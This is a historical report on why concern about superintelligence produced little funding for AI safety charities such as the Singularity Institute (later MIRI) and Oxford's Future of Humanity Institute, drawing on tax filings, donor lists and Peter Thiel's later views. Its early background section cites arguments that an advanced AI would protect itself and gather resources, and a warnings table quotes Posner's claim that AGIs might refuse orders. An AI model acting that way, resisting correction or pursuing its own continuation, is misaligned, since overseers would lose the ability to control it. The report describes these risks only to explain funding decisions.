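# The gap between concern about superintelligence and donations to AI safety, 2000 to 2017

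## The first organisations and what they asked donors to pay for

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every intellectual task. From 2000 to the mid-2010s, scientists, writers and technology founders, some of them very wealthy, warned that such a machine could be catastrophic. Yet the groups working on the danger had small budgets and relied on a few large donors.

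Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-described AI researcher, founded the first organisation in this history, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the second, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, in 2005. The Singularity Institute at first wanted to build a superintelligence, and AI was one of many topics at the Oxford institute, so neither began by asking for money to make AI safe in the present sense of the phrase. These early aims are relevant to why worried people gave so little, because people decide whether to give partly on the basis of what a charity proposes to do with the money.

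### The worry

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in 1965, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better at it than people are could design a better machine or rewrite itself, and the improved version would be better still at designing the next. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first machine able to do this would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

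Most of the later worry concerns that proviso and does not depend on the machine being hostile. A program pursues the goal its makers wrote down, which may not be the goal they had in mind. In Bostrom's 2003 example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. If he was right, a harmless-sounding goal offers little protection. People who accept the arguments about both rapid improvement and mistaken goals see an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects.

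*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a 2011 post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the practical argument that few of the many people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) took safety seriously. AGI means AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The post argues that if a careless group succeeded in building it, the machine might become very powerful very quickly.

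### From building the machine to making it safe

Yudkowsky's original case for an institute presented AI as a way to save humanity from another technology. In January 2000, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) named nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. Yudkowsky used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He planned to reach it by building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

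He also set out what a charity could do at each level of funding. He warned that even the order of magnitude of the figures was a guess.

| Money available | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to obtain charitable status, and a board able to accept gifts |
| Roughly $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one on a new programming language called Flare and Yudkowsky himself on the core design of the AI |
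| Roughly $10 million | Full development teams, professional writers, a paid recruiter of volunteers and corporate users, conventions |
| Roughly $100 million to $1 billion, or more | Enough, he thought, to reach the Singularity, and perhaps to beat the nanotechnology deadline |

Yudkowsky expected the early money to come almost entirely from private foundations and wealthy individuals, the latter mostly in Silicon Valley. He preferred individuals because foundations usually tie a grant to a particular project, whereas a rich supporter might let the Institute spend the money wherever it would do most good. He hoped the Institute would become "the charity of choice for every technomillionaire". He ruled out venture capital because a start-up would take too long, an investor would probably insist on keeping the design secret, and profit was not the purpose.

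After the founding he marked much of this plan obsolete, because a small private team now seemed enough to build a seed AI. The Institute still asked donors to help pay for building a superintelligence. On 8 April 2001 Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, told a mailing list that the Institute was taking donations, which American donors could deduct from tax. A fuller notice went to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation whose members overlapped with his audience. That notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, described the current work as analysis and the long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level.

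The Institute's donors were also paying for work on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligent machine whose goals are reliably good for people. In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gave the subject a book-length treatment, covering how such a machine's goals might work and how its psychology might differ from a human's. The Institute launched a programming language, Flare, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003 (Timelines, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). According to a Wikipedia entry that a blogger reposted as *Yudkowsky* (2005), the staff concluded that a new language was the wrong way to attack a problem whose theoretical foundations they did not yet understand. The old entry is weak evidence of their reasons, but the cancellation itself is not in doubt.

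The charity, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that giving such a machine human values would be a problem in its own right, and most of the research then shifted to that problem.

The Institute's public wording changed more slowly. A blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), quotes the Institute's website of that spring, which described a charity "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". On its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, the Institute said its mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007, as Timelines records, it wrote of developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and of fostering a research community around it. From 2010 the aim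 was to develop the *theory* of safe self-improving AI and to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. The 2013 wording begins with ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact and ends with building such an intelligence, only "as necessary".

Rich people who feared superintelligence in 2002 and looked up the only charity in the field would have found that it proposed to build a superintelligence. Some may have decided not to donate for that reason alone. No survey of such people exists, but this possibility is a reason to be careful about assuming that every early non-donor was indifferent.

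What donors paid for also changed. From 2006 the Institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, and the Institute set up a visiting fellows programme that recruited from its readers. Yudkowsky had said as early as 2003 that the project needed "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped that writing about rationality would attract them. By 2011 donors were paying for a little research and a good deal of recruiting people who could do more.

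### Oxford's broader request

The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford asked donors to fund a much wider range of work. Its first web page listed four programmes: global catastrophic risks, human potential, the ethics of human enhancement, and the impacts of future technologies. The page mentioned artificial intelligence once, alongside molecular manufacturing in the fourth programme. The institute offered funders a search for "high-leverage points where a moderate investment of resources could bring enormous benefits".

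The Future of Humanity Institute's first money covered three years and came through a new Oxford school funded by the technology author James Martin. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history that makes no claim to be unbiased, remembers the early period as short of funds. The institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. A European Union project on human enhancement helped to pay the bills from 2006 to 2008, and staff felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. AI became a main focus only around 2010 and 2011, after the AI chapter of a book that Bostrom had begun in 2009 outgrew the rest of it. The institute held its first conference explicitly on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The school's direct support ended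 in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*.

Sandberg reproduces a complaint from inside the group that too little private money forced the staff to chase academic grants, which pulled them towards less relevant work. A private donor might then see that work and decide not to give. Yudkowsky had foreseen the first of these problems in 2000, when he worried about foundation money that comes tied to the foundation's own interests.

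### Two meanings of "funding gap"

One of the two things people mean by "funding gap" when they discuss this history is the difference between how many people voiced alarm and how much they gave, or the "concern-donation gap". *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety* describes such a gap between 2000 and 2010. Large donors were scarce and, with few exceptions, unwilling to commit large sums to such an esoteric cause, so small donors supplied a substantial part of the Singularity Institute's budget.

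The other gap is between what a charity receives and what it could use. Charity evaluators call this "room for more funding", the amount of extra money a charity could put to good use now. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) describes what the Institute would do at two levels of funding. If donations held steady, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and return to research, and the Institute would redesign its website and invite four to eight more research associates. If donations rose by $500,000 and stayed there, it would also hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme for mathematics and computing prodigies, offer large prizes for solving important problems, and bring in professors on sabbatical. By its own estimate, then, the Institute had room for at least $500,000 more, though an outsider might put the figure lower. Donations were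 coming in slowly. When Louie (2011) posted *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, the Institute still had four-fifths of that target to raise.

The gap between concern and donations can be wide even when charities have no room for more funding. Suppose a charity can use $1 million, and one of a thousand worried people gives the full amount. The charity needs no more money, though the other 999 people have given nothing. Or suppose nobody gives because no charity has a plan worth paying for. The concern-donation gap is then as wide as it can be, and the room for more funding is zero. In that case, better projects might narrow the gap, but better fundraising would not.

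### Five conditions for a gift

A rich person who has voiced concern about superintelligence will donate only if they also reach several separate judgements, all in favour of giving.

1. She thinks the risk is real, and not merely an interesting thing to talk about. Informed people disagreed on this. The economist Robin Hanson spent November and December of 2008 debating with Yudkowsky whether an intelligence explosion was likely.
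2. She thinks that work done now can help. One can believe in the danger and still suppose that it lies too far off, or is too poorly understood, for research in 2005 to make any difference.
3. She trusts a recipient. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) mentions that followers of GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, had asked several times for its view on the value of a donation to the Singularity Institute. The question was a natural one. A year later the Singularity Institute was calling itself the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, so a donor who doubted it had few other places to go, and its plan still listed audited accounts and a conflict-of-interest policy among the things to be done.
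4. She pays instead of waiting for others to pay. If someone makes superintelligence safe, everyone benefits, including those who gave nothing. Economists call it free riding to enjoy such a benefit without contributing.
5. She prefers a gift to an investment. Yudkowsky had turned away from venture capital, but a technology founder could still buy a share of an AI company, hoping for influence over it and a return as well.

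The scheme is this report's own way of sorting the explanations that funders and advocates gave, and the numbers in this example are invented. If 1,000 concerned rich people faced the five conditions in turn, and half of those who reached each condition passed it, 500 would remain after the first, 250 after the second and about 31 after the fifth. About 3 per cent would give, although no condition stopped more than half of the people who reached it.

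This multiplication treats the conditions as independent, but they may not be. Someone who learned of the risk from the Singularity Institute's staff probably trusts them more than a stranger would, so the same people may tend to pass both the first condition and the third. The number of donors could range from 500, if the same 500 people passed all five conditions, to zero, if everyone who believed in the risk distrusted every recipient. The result is also sensitive to each step. If nine in ten people trusted a recipient instead of half, there would be 56 donors instead of 31.

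Adding more conditions would always give a smaller number, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that these five are the right ones. But it does show that most of a thousand worried people could be sincere even if only a few dozen of them donated. It also leaves out the size of each donation. In a field this small, one very rich person who met all five conditions could add more to a charity's budget than the other thirty donors combined.

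## Who voiced concern, who gave, and how much

Few worried people donated, as expected given the five conditions. The size of the gap is harder to establish. Most of the famous warnings were a sentence or a chapter long and left open what people should fund, and a gift becomes public only when the donor or charity discloses it or it appears in a tax filing.

### Four warnings

MIRI's *Top Contributors* is the most detailed public list of early donors. It names the people and organisations that have given MIRI at least $5,000 in total and are willing to be acknowledged. The last column below is based on this list.

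| Who | When and where | The claim | Gift on public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems | April 2000, *Wired* | Robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, and people should give up the most dangerous research | None among MIRI's named donors |
| Richard Posner, American judge and legal scholar | November 2004, in the book *Catastrophe* | AGIs might become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species | None among MIRI's named donors |
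| Stephen Hawking, with the scientists Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek | May 2014, *The Independent* | Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learn to avoid the risks | None among MIRI's named donors, though Tegmark had just co-founded a new charity, the Future of Life Institute |
| Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | January 2015, a public question session on Reddit | Machines will first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, and a few decades later their intelligence will be strong enough to be a concern | None among MIRI's named donors |

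The lack of a recorded gift does not prove that these seven people gave nothing. MIRI's list leaves out totals below $5,000, anonymous gifts, and all gifts to Oxford or other recipients. It also omits at least one large early donor, Robert Zahra, who gave the Singularity Institute $123,000 in 2007, according to its tax filings.

The four warnings called for different things. In 2000, a gift to the Singularity Institute would have paid for an attempt to build the kind of machine Joy wanted people to give up. Posner wrote mainly about law and public policy, so a reader he had persuaded might sooner have written to a legislator than given to a charity. He also seems to have had no link to the people asking for money, since Timelines quotes a 2013 MIRI post that describes his analysis as independent of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. Hawking and his co-authors came closest to an appeal for funds.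 They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside a few small non-profit institutes, naming MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute among them. But they were scientists, and not obviously in a position to finance the research themselves. Gates could have financed it, but he placed the danger decades away.

Two of the four warnings date from 2014 and 2015, so they can't show who held back in 2005 or 2010. Before 2014, far fewer prominent people had said anything so definite. The standard AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, first mentioned Friendly AI in its third edition, in December 2009. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writer on smarter-than-human machines, took a very positive view of them. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, told the Singularity Institute's staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with the Institute,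 such as by speaking at its Singularity Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission. Comparing Hawking's 2014 statement with the Institute's 2008 budget therefore makes the gap look wider than it was in 2008.

### The Singularity Institute's accounts

Most tax-exempt charities in the United States file a yearly public return called Form 990. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong post about the Institute (SIAI), examines its returns for 2002 to 2009. The early returns report tiny sums. For 2002 to 2004, the Institute filed the short version of the form, which is for small charities. That version is now open to charities with revenue below $200,000, according to ProPublica's tax data page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and the limit was lower in those years. The Institute reported a balance of $95,105 at the start of 2006.

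Donations began to rise that year, and Reinhart traced the rise to a few large donors. The first was Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal. Between December 2005 and February 2006, he offered to match other people's gifts up to $100,000, about as much as the charity held at the start of 2006, and other donors gave enough to reach that limit. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Those gifts totaled $323,000, most of the year's donations.

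Reinhart was worried about superintelligence but had never given to the Institute. When he examined its accounts, he found that it had taken in more than it spent in every year except 2008 and that it relied heavily on major donors. He had expected it to lose money and depend on many small donations from futurism enthusiasts. What he found was enough to persuade him to give, and MIRI's list now credits a Brandon Reinhart with $50,050.

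The filings give fuller figures from 2010. The table rounds them to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Year | Contributions | Programme income | Sales of assets | Total revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | none | $915,000 | $645,000 | $440,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | none | $946,000 | $956,000 | $430,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $332,000 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 | $752,000 |
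| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $366,000 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 | $1,778,000 |

Contributions over the four years came to just under $3.8 million. This is the figure to use when comparing concern with donations, because revenue also includes money that nobody donated. Programme income, which supplied 30 per cent of the Institute's revenue in 2011, came from the Singularity Summit, at least up to the time of Reinhart's post, and conference ticket purchases are not donations. The Institute sold the Summit in December 2012, which explains why this income then disappeared and probably explains some of the asset sales. Small items such as interest make up the rest of the revenue.

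In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky estimated that full development teams would cost roughly $10 million. The Institute had almost certainly not received that much in total by the end of 2013. It took in about $630,000 in 2009 and $5.2 million from 2010 to 2013. To reach $10 million, it would have needed to average more than $500,000 a year from 2001 to 2008, and in at least three of those years it was small enough to use the short form.

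The charity, now called MIRI, was less clearly short of money in 2013. It spent barely half as much as in the year before and ended the year with assets worth two and a half years of spending. It had given up its conference, and in April it announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. Mathematicians take time to find, and MIRI announced several new hires the following March, so it may have been holding the surplus to pay future staff. Still, someone who looked at the accounts in December 2013 could reasonably have concluded that a further $50,000 would go unspent for a while.

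MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) puts the growth in funding since 2012 at about 75 per cent, counting only donations and grants, but contributions in its filings grew by 32 per cent. MIRI warned that comparing the two years was awkward because it had become a very different organisation, and it may have left out some 2012 gifts for that reason. Whichever figure is right for 2012, contributions in 2013 were still below $1.4 million.

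### What the staff told GiveWell in 2011

In February 2011, Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, and his colleagues told Karnofsky that total spending was around $500,000 a year and that income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, added by email that gross receipts had been $631,794 for 2009 and would be higher for 2010. She and Karnofsky agreed to leave the other figures as rough estimates.

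The four full-time employees they listed earned modest salaries.

| Person | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar, president | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | about $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon | $36,000 |

These salaries add up to about $226,000. The fellows programme cost another $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. Fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. Salaries and the fellows programme together account for about four-fifths of the $500,000. The Summit brought in slightly more than it cost, so there was little else to cut.

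Some people gave by accepting lower pay, which no donor list records. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer in private industry, and a research fellow living on room and board was also giving up a good deal. Nobody has put a value on these forgone wages. If, hypothetically, five people each gave up $40,000 a year, the total would be $200,000 a year, nearly as much as Thiel's gift.

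Thiel's $250,000 was 36 to 50 per cent of the Institute's income, if the staff's range of $500,000 to $700,000 is right. The 2010 filing suggests a smaller share, 33 per cent of the $756,000 in contributions or 27 per cent of the $915,000 in total revenue. The two sets of figures may cover different twelve-month periods, since the staff spoke in February of "the last year".

By the staff's estimates, the Institute would have had between $250,000 and $450,000 without Thiel to cover $500,000 of spending. The shortfall would have been between a manageable $50,000 and $250,000, which was more than all four salaries combined. Based on the filing, however, the Institute would have had revenue of about $665,000 without him and spending of $645,000, so it would just have broken even. It also had $440,000 in net assets at the end of 2010, enough to cover the larger shortfall for about 21 months.

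The Institute would probably have survived Thiel's departure, at least for a year or two, but would have struggled to grow. It spent $956,000 in 2011, and losing $250,000 that year would have used up more than half its reserves. The calculation also leaves out any effect on other donors. If some gave because Thiel was matching their gifts, or because his name reassured them, the Institute would have lost more than his own donations.

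The Institute was not asking strangers for money at the time. When Karnofsky asked in February whether substantially more funding would lead to more activity, the staff answered that they had no immediate plans for it. They liked to keep a small surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire. Vassar's idea for a panel of experts to interpret research on subjects such as nutrition needed funding, though perhaps not through the Institute. A project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork for it. Later that year, the *Strategic Plan* described what the Institute would do with another $500,000.

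### Who supplied the money

MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its whole history. Fewer than 200 of them appear on its list of people and organisations that have given $5,000 or more. The totals on that list run to April 2026, however, and most of the largest donors started giving long after the period of small budgets. Six of them, all of whom started after 2013, have given about $27 million in total, seven times what all donors together gave from 2010 to 2013. The six include Open Philanthropy, at $15.9 million, and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, at $5.4 million.

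The list has no dates, so the earlier gifts have to come from other records.

| Donor | Lifetime total on MIRI's list | What is known of the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Thiel gave from the winter of 2005–06 until 2015, so a large part probably came before 2014 |
| Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype | $1,631,447 | He offered matching money in December 2010, but much of the total came later |
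| Edwin Evans, a technology entrepreneur who later chaired MIRI's board | $639,196 | He offered matching money with Tallinn in December 2010 and was still giving in the 2020s |
| Brian Cartmell | $146,700 | At least $75,000 in 2007 |
| Robert Zahra | not listed | $123,000 in 2007 |
| Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency founder | $773,137 | $500,000 of it in January 2014 |

Thiel was very likely the largest donor before 2014 by a wide margin, although he and Tallinn look about equal here. The current version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, which ranks the largest donors, puts Tallinn just above the Thiel Foundation. An older version, whose tax filings stop at 2022, ranked him below the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a grantmaker whose total is now $1,101,000. His total was therefore no more than that at the time, and at least $530,000 has been added since. Timelines lists $823,000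 that he gave or earmarked in 2020 alone. If MIRI had credited those gifts to him by the time of the older ranking, less than $280,000 remains for all his earlier giving. The totals for active donors also include any matching money that their gifts attracted.

The large donors also helped run the charity. A commenter on Reinhart's post in 2011 described a board made up of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. Unlike outsiders, these people could check for themselves how the Institute spent their money, which may be one reason the inner circle gave so much and strangers so little.

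The wider public gave little support. In the same discussion Louie Helm, who helped the Institute raise money, complained that it was stuck at $9,606 on Causes.com, a site for giving to charity through Facebook. It ranked roughly 350th in popularity there, behind Romania Animal Rescue and an art foundation for children in the Haitian town of Jacmel. Helm admitted that the Institute also raised money elsewhere, but pointed out that the other charities did too. His appeal brought in a little money, and a reader noted in the same thread that the total had passed $10,000.

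MIRI's 2013 matching drives followed a similar pattern. In August, MIRI (2013) thanked "dozens of donors" for $400,000, raised in its largest fundraiser up to then. If there were as many as a hundred donors, the average gift was $4,000. That winter Thiel offered to match up to $250,000, giving three dollars for every dollar from people who had not yet donated $5,000 in total and now promised to do so. MIRI did not expect to reach the limit unless many people took up the three-to-one offer, which means it doubted that its ordinary supporters would give $250,000 between them, even with every dollar doubled.

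### Oxford, and a school in California

The Future of Humanity Institute's funding is harder to trace. It was part of Oxford University, so it filed no Form 990, and the histories describe its funders but don't give its yearly income. If Bostrom and his three early colleagues each cost $100,000 a year with overheads, which is a guess, the institute would have spent about $400,000 a year, close to the Singularity Institute's spending at the end of the decade.

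Adding that money would do little to close the gap between concern and donations. It came largely from James Martin and the European Union, and little of it can have come from people who donated because they had read about superintelligence and become worried.

For comparison, the Monterey Institute, a small graduate school in California that belonged to Middlebury College, received $3.1 million in gifts in the academic year 2012–13 and $6.5 million the next year, according to Middlebury's *Thanks in Order as Gifts to the Monterey Institute Double*. The second figure is well above the total contributions to the Singularity Institute and MIRI from 2010 to 2013. Monterey also used matching challenges. For four years in a row, it raised more than $1 million in gifts of $5,000 or more, which each time prompted an anonymous donor to give $500,000. In June 2014, a drive among its former students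 brought in 541 gifts worth just over $125,000, an average of about $230.

A school has former students who know what their money buys and feel some loyalty to the place. MIRI's only comparable group was the readers of LessWrong, so the comparison does not prove that people cared more about a graduate school than about human extinction. But the small budgets cannot be excused on the grounds that larger sums were out of reach, since a minor American institution could raise this much and a few rich people could easily have given it.

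### Whether mild concern explains the small gifts

A sceptic could argue that there was never much of a gap to explain. Saying that a risk deserves attention is a weaker claim than saying that someone should pay to reduce it, and weaker still than saying that you should pay now and knowing whom to pay. Joy, Posner and Gates said that the risk deserved attention. Hawking and his co-authors went further and said, in effect, that someone should do more research. None of them said in those statements that readers should give money to a particular charity. On this view, the famous warnings are consistent with the small budgets, because people who are mildly worried give small amounts.

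Even strong concern does not always lead to a donation. In 2011, Karnofsky told the Institute's staff he agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a friendly one, if it came first, would be astronomically beneficial. He accepted far more of the argument than someone would need to accept to agree with Gates's few sentences. But he doubted that the Institute's particular work would help, and GiveWell did not recommend it.

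The weak point in the sceptic's argument is how little money was involved. A philanthropist who gave away $20 million a year and thought superintelligence deserved 1 per cent of it would be only mildly concerned, but would give $200,000, a fifth of the Singularity Institute's contributions in 2012. Five such donors would have doubled those contributions. Even mild concern among the very rich should therefore have raised the charity's income substantially, but there is little sign that it did, outside Thiel, Tallinn and a few others.

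One defence of the sceptic is that few philanthropists divide their money in proportion to their worries. A donor who gives everything to the cause she ranks first gives nothing to the one she ranks fifth, even if she sincerely cares about it. A donor who spreads her money may still decide that a $200,000 gift is too small to justify spending weeks investigating an odd charity. Mild concern would then often lead to no gift. Some wealthy founders did make modest gifts, though MIRI's list has few of them. It includes $25,000 from Martine Rothblatt, who founded the company behind Sirius satellite radio, and $10,000 from the internet entrepreneur Gil Elbaz.

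The other defence is that there may not yet have been five such philanthropists. It is hard to name five people with that kind of money who had publicly said before 2014 that superintelligence worried them. This seems the better defence, and one could test it by counting the wealthy people who voiced this concern in interviews and speeches from 2005 to 2013, though nobody appears to have done so.

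The size of the gap depends a good deal on how concern is defined. If it means explicit support for the Singularity Institute's mission, there was almost no gap among the most prominent endorsers. The staff answered Karnofsky's remark about endorsements by naming Thiel and Tallinn as probably the biggest two, and both were donors. This test is somewhat circular, since giving money is one way to become known as an endorser. If concern means any public statement of worry, the gap was wide, and it includes people who wanted something quite different from what the Institute offered. The most useful definition lies between these and covers people who thought that the danger was real and that someone ought to work on it now, whether or not they liked the Institute. Karnofsky came close to meeting it, and so did Hawking and his co-authors.

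The year 2014 is a small test of whether more prominent warnings increase donations by themselves. Hawking's article appeared in May and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that summer. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in contributions over the year, about 7 per cent less than in 2013. McCaleb had given $500,000 of this in cryptocurrency in January, before either publication. If MIRI counted his gift at that value, everyone else gave about $740,000, little more than half of the previous year's total. Some of the fall may reflect timing, because fundraising drives that run across the new year can shift gifts from one year to the next. Donors can also take longer than a few months to respond to a warning, and they may not give to MIRI, the oldest charity. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which was less than a year old.

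## Why the first large donors gave

Not all of the early large donors gave because they feared superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn clearly did, but Brian Atkins helped set up a charity that intended to build a superintelligence, James Martin paid for a school with much wider interests, and Peter Thiel later said he had seen the Singularity Institute as a force for faster progress. Jed McCaleb's reasons are harder to establish. These motives affect the size of the gap between concern and donations, because if some of the largest gifts came from enthusiasm for AI or a general interest in the future, worry about superintelligence produced even less money than the accounts suggest.

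### Brian Atkins

Atkins helped create the Singularity Institute in July 2000, so he did not have to decide whether to trust it. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky had posted his plan for reaching the Singularity almost seven months earlier, to three mailing lists for people who hoped technology would transform humanity. As an internet entrepreneur, Atkins could easily have come across the idea there, but this is a guess.

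The purpose of his money is clearer. If the founder believed in the charity's stated mission of creating a Friendly AI, he was paying to have one built, and the benefits he expected from it probably mattered to him at least as much as the danger of someone else building it badly.

MIRI does not name Atkins among its top contributors, but it names only people who want the recognition. For 2002 to 2004 the Institute filed the short tax return, which only charities taking in less than $100,000 a year could then use. So Atkins gave it less than $300,000 over those three years, and probably far less. This limit excludes anything he paid for directly and anything he gave in 2000 and 2001, when a founder's money would have mattered most. Reinhart did not name him among the three large donors for 2007, so the Institute had by then found other people to rely on.

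### James Martin

Martin gave Oxford University the money for a new school, which supported the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005. The school's original name, the James Martin 21st Century School, suggests how broad his interests were. Bostrom and his colleagues chose what to study, and they made AI a main focus only five or six years after that support began. Martin's gift therefore helped fund research on superintelligence, although he did not choose the subject.

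If the institute cost about $400,000 a year, as guessed earlier, its first three years cost $1.2 million, a little less than Thiel gave the Singularity Institute over a decade. Martin's school paid only part of this, because the European Union and the Bright Horizons Foundation also contributed, and most of the work had nothing to do with AI. If a tenth of it did (an invented figure), the school spent at most $120,000 on AI in those three years.

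Because the gift was broad, Martin needed only to think that the long-term future deserved study at a good university, not that superintelligence was a serious danger or that anyone could do something about it in 2005. A donor who had judged the institute that year by its plans for AI would have found almost nothing to fund. The money gave Bostrom years to publish on many subjects and build an academic reputation, which probably helped *Superintelligence* find readers in 2014.

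### Peter Thiel

Thiel's first recorded support for the Singularity Institute was the matching offer of December 2005. Ten months earlier, the Institute had moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Thiel lived. Timelines credits the leadership of Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004 to 2009, with winning Thiel as a donor and "enthusiastic endorser".

Thiel soon joined the Institute's board of advisers, on 13 February 2006, six days before the matching offer closed. In September 2007 he gave a party at his San Francisco home to launch the second Singularity Summit. The interviewer in Reason's *Technology Is at the Center* met him there, among perhaps a hundred guests from the technology world. The Thiel Foundation's $1,627,000 averages about $160,000 a year over the roughly ten years in which he gave, though in 2010 he supplied about a third of all contributions.

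The Institute resembled other projects that Thiel funded. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a LessWrong post, lists anti-ageing research, a project to build settlements at sea, and a group called Leverage Research. Few other philanthropists would have funded most of these. Venture capitalists back many ventures that will probably fail because one might succeed enormously, and Thiel may have thought of his gifts in the same way. Someone who gives like this need not think that a catastrophe is likely, or even that the recipient will probably achieve much.

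Thiel does not seem to have been very frightened of AI. After a lecture drawn from his 2014 book *Zero to One*, someone asked whether he feared it as much as Elon Musk did. Thiel answered that he was in favour of technology in all its forms, but that general AI would be very strange, like aliens landing, and would raise political questions more than economic ones. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* reports this exchange and gives its own summary of his view, which is that AGI was a real issue but very distant, so he worried less than Musk.

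### Thiel's later account

In a talk to the Oxford Union, a student debating society, Thiel described what he thought he had supported. *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends*, a blog post from 30 January 2023, transcribes part of the talk and describes it as recent. Thiel said that people in the early 2000s told a mostly hopeful story about AI. In his account, they knew that a machine smarter than any human would be dangerous and that making it friendly would take hard work, but they wanted to build it. He remembered the Singularity Institute as pushing for faster progress, with a little care.

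By 2015, Thiel had got back in touch with many of the people involved, and they no longer seemed to him to be pushing AI as fast. He thought the project had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and that they had turned into Luddites. He saw an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky as confirmation. Yudkowsky had written that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making AI safe, and that the remaining task was to help it die with slightly more dignity. Thiel replied that people who would not even try very hard did not deserve to die with much dignity.

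The Institute's stated purposes partly support his memory. The table sets them beside his known gifts and offers.

| Years | Purpose on the tax filings, in brief | Thiel's known support |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI | Matched gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, self-modifying AGI and a research community around it | $125,000 in 2007 |
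| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI | About $250,000 in the year to February 2011 |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build it only as necessary | Offered to match up to $250,000 in the winter of 2013–14 |

When Thiel began to give, the Institute intended to build a superintelligence, and it later funded work on AGI. In 2007 Ben Goertzel, who was developing AGI software, became its director of research. In 2008 a grant from the Institute helped to start OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and Google funded eleven interns to work on the software that summer. A donor that year who believed he was paying people to build AGI was therefore at least partly right. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the Institute had lost interest in OpenCog.

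Thiel's memory is less reliable on how much the Institute worried about AI. The danger was a large part of what its staff talked about. In 2005, the year of his first matching offer, they gave talks on AI and existential risk, including at Stanford, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for an academic book on global catastrophic risks. The word "Friendly" had also been in the Institute's stated purpose from the start. Thiel probably knew about these concerns and saw the danger as an engineering problem that the builders would solve along the way.

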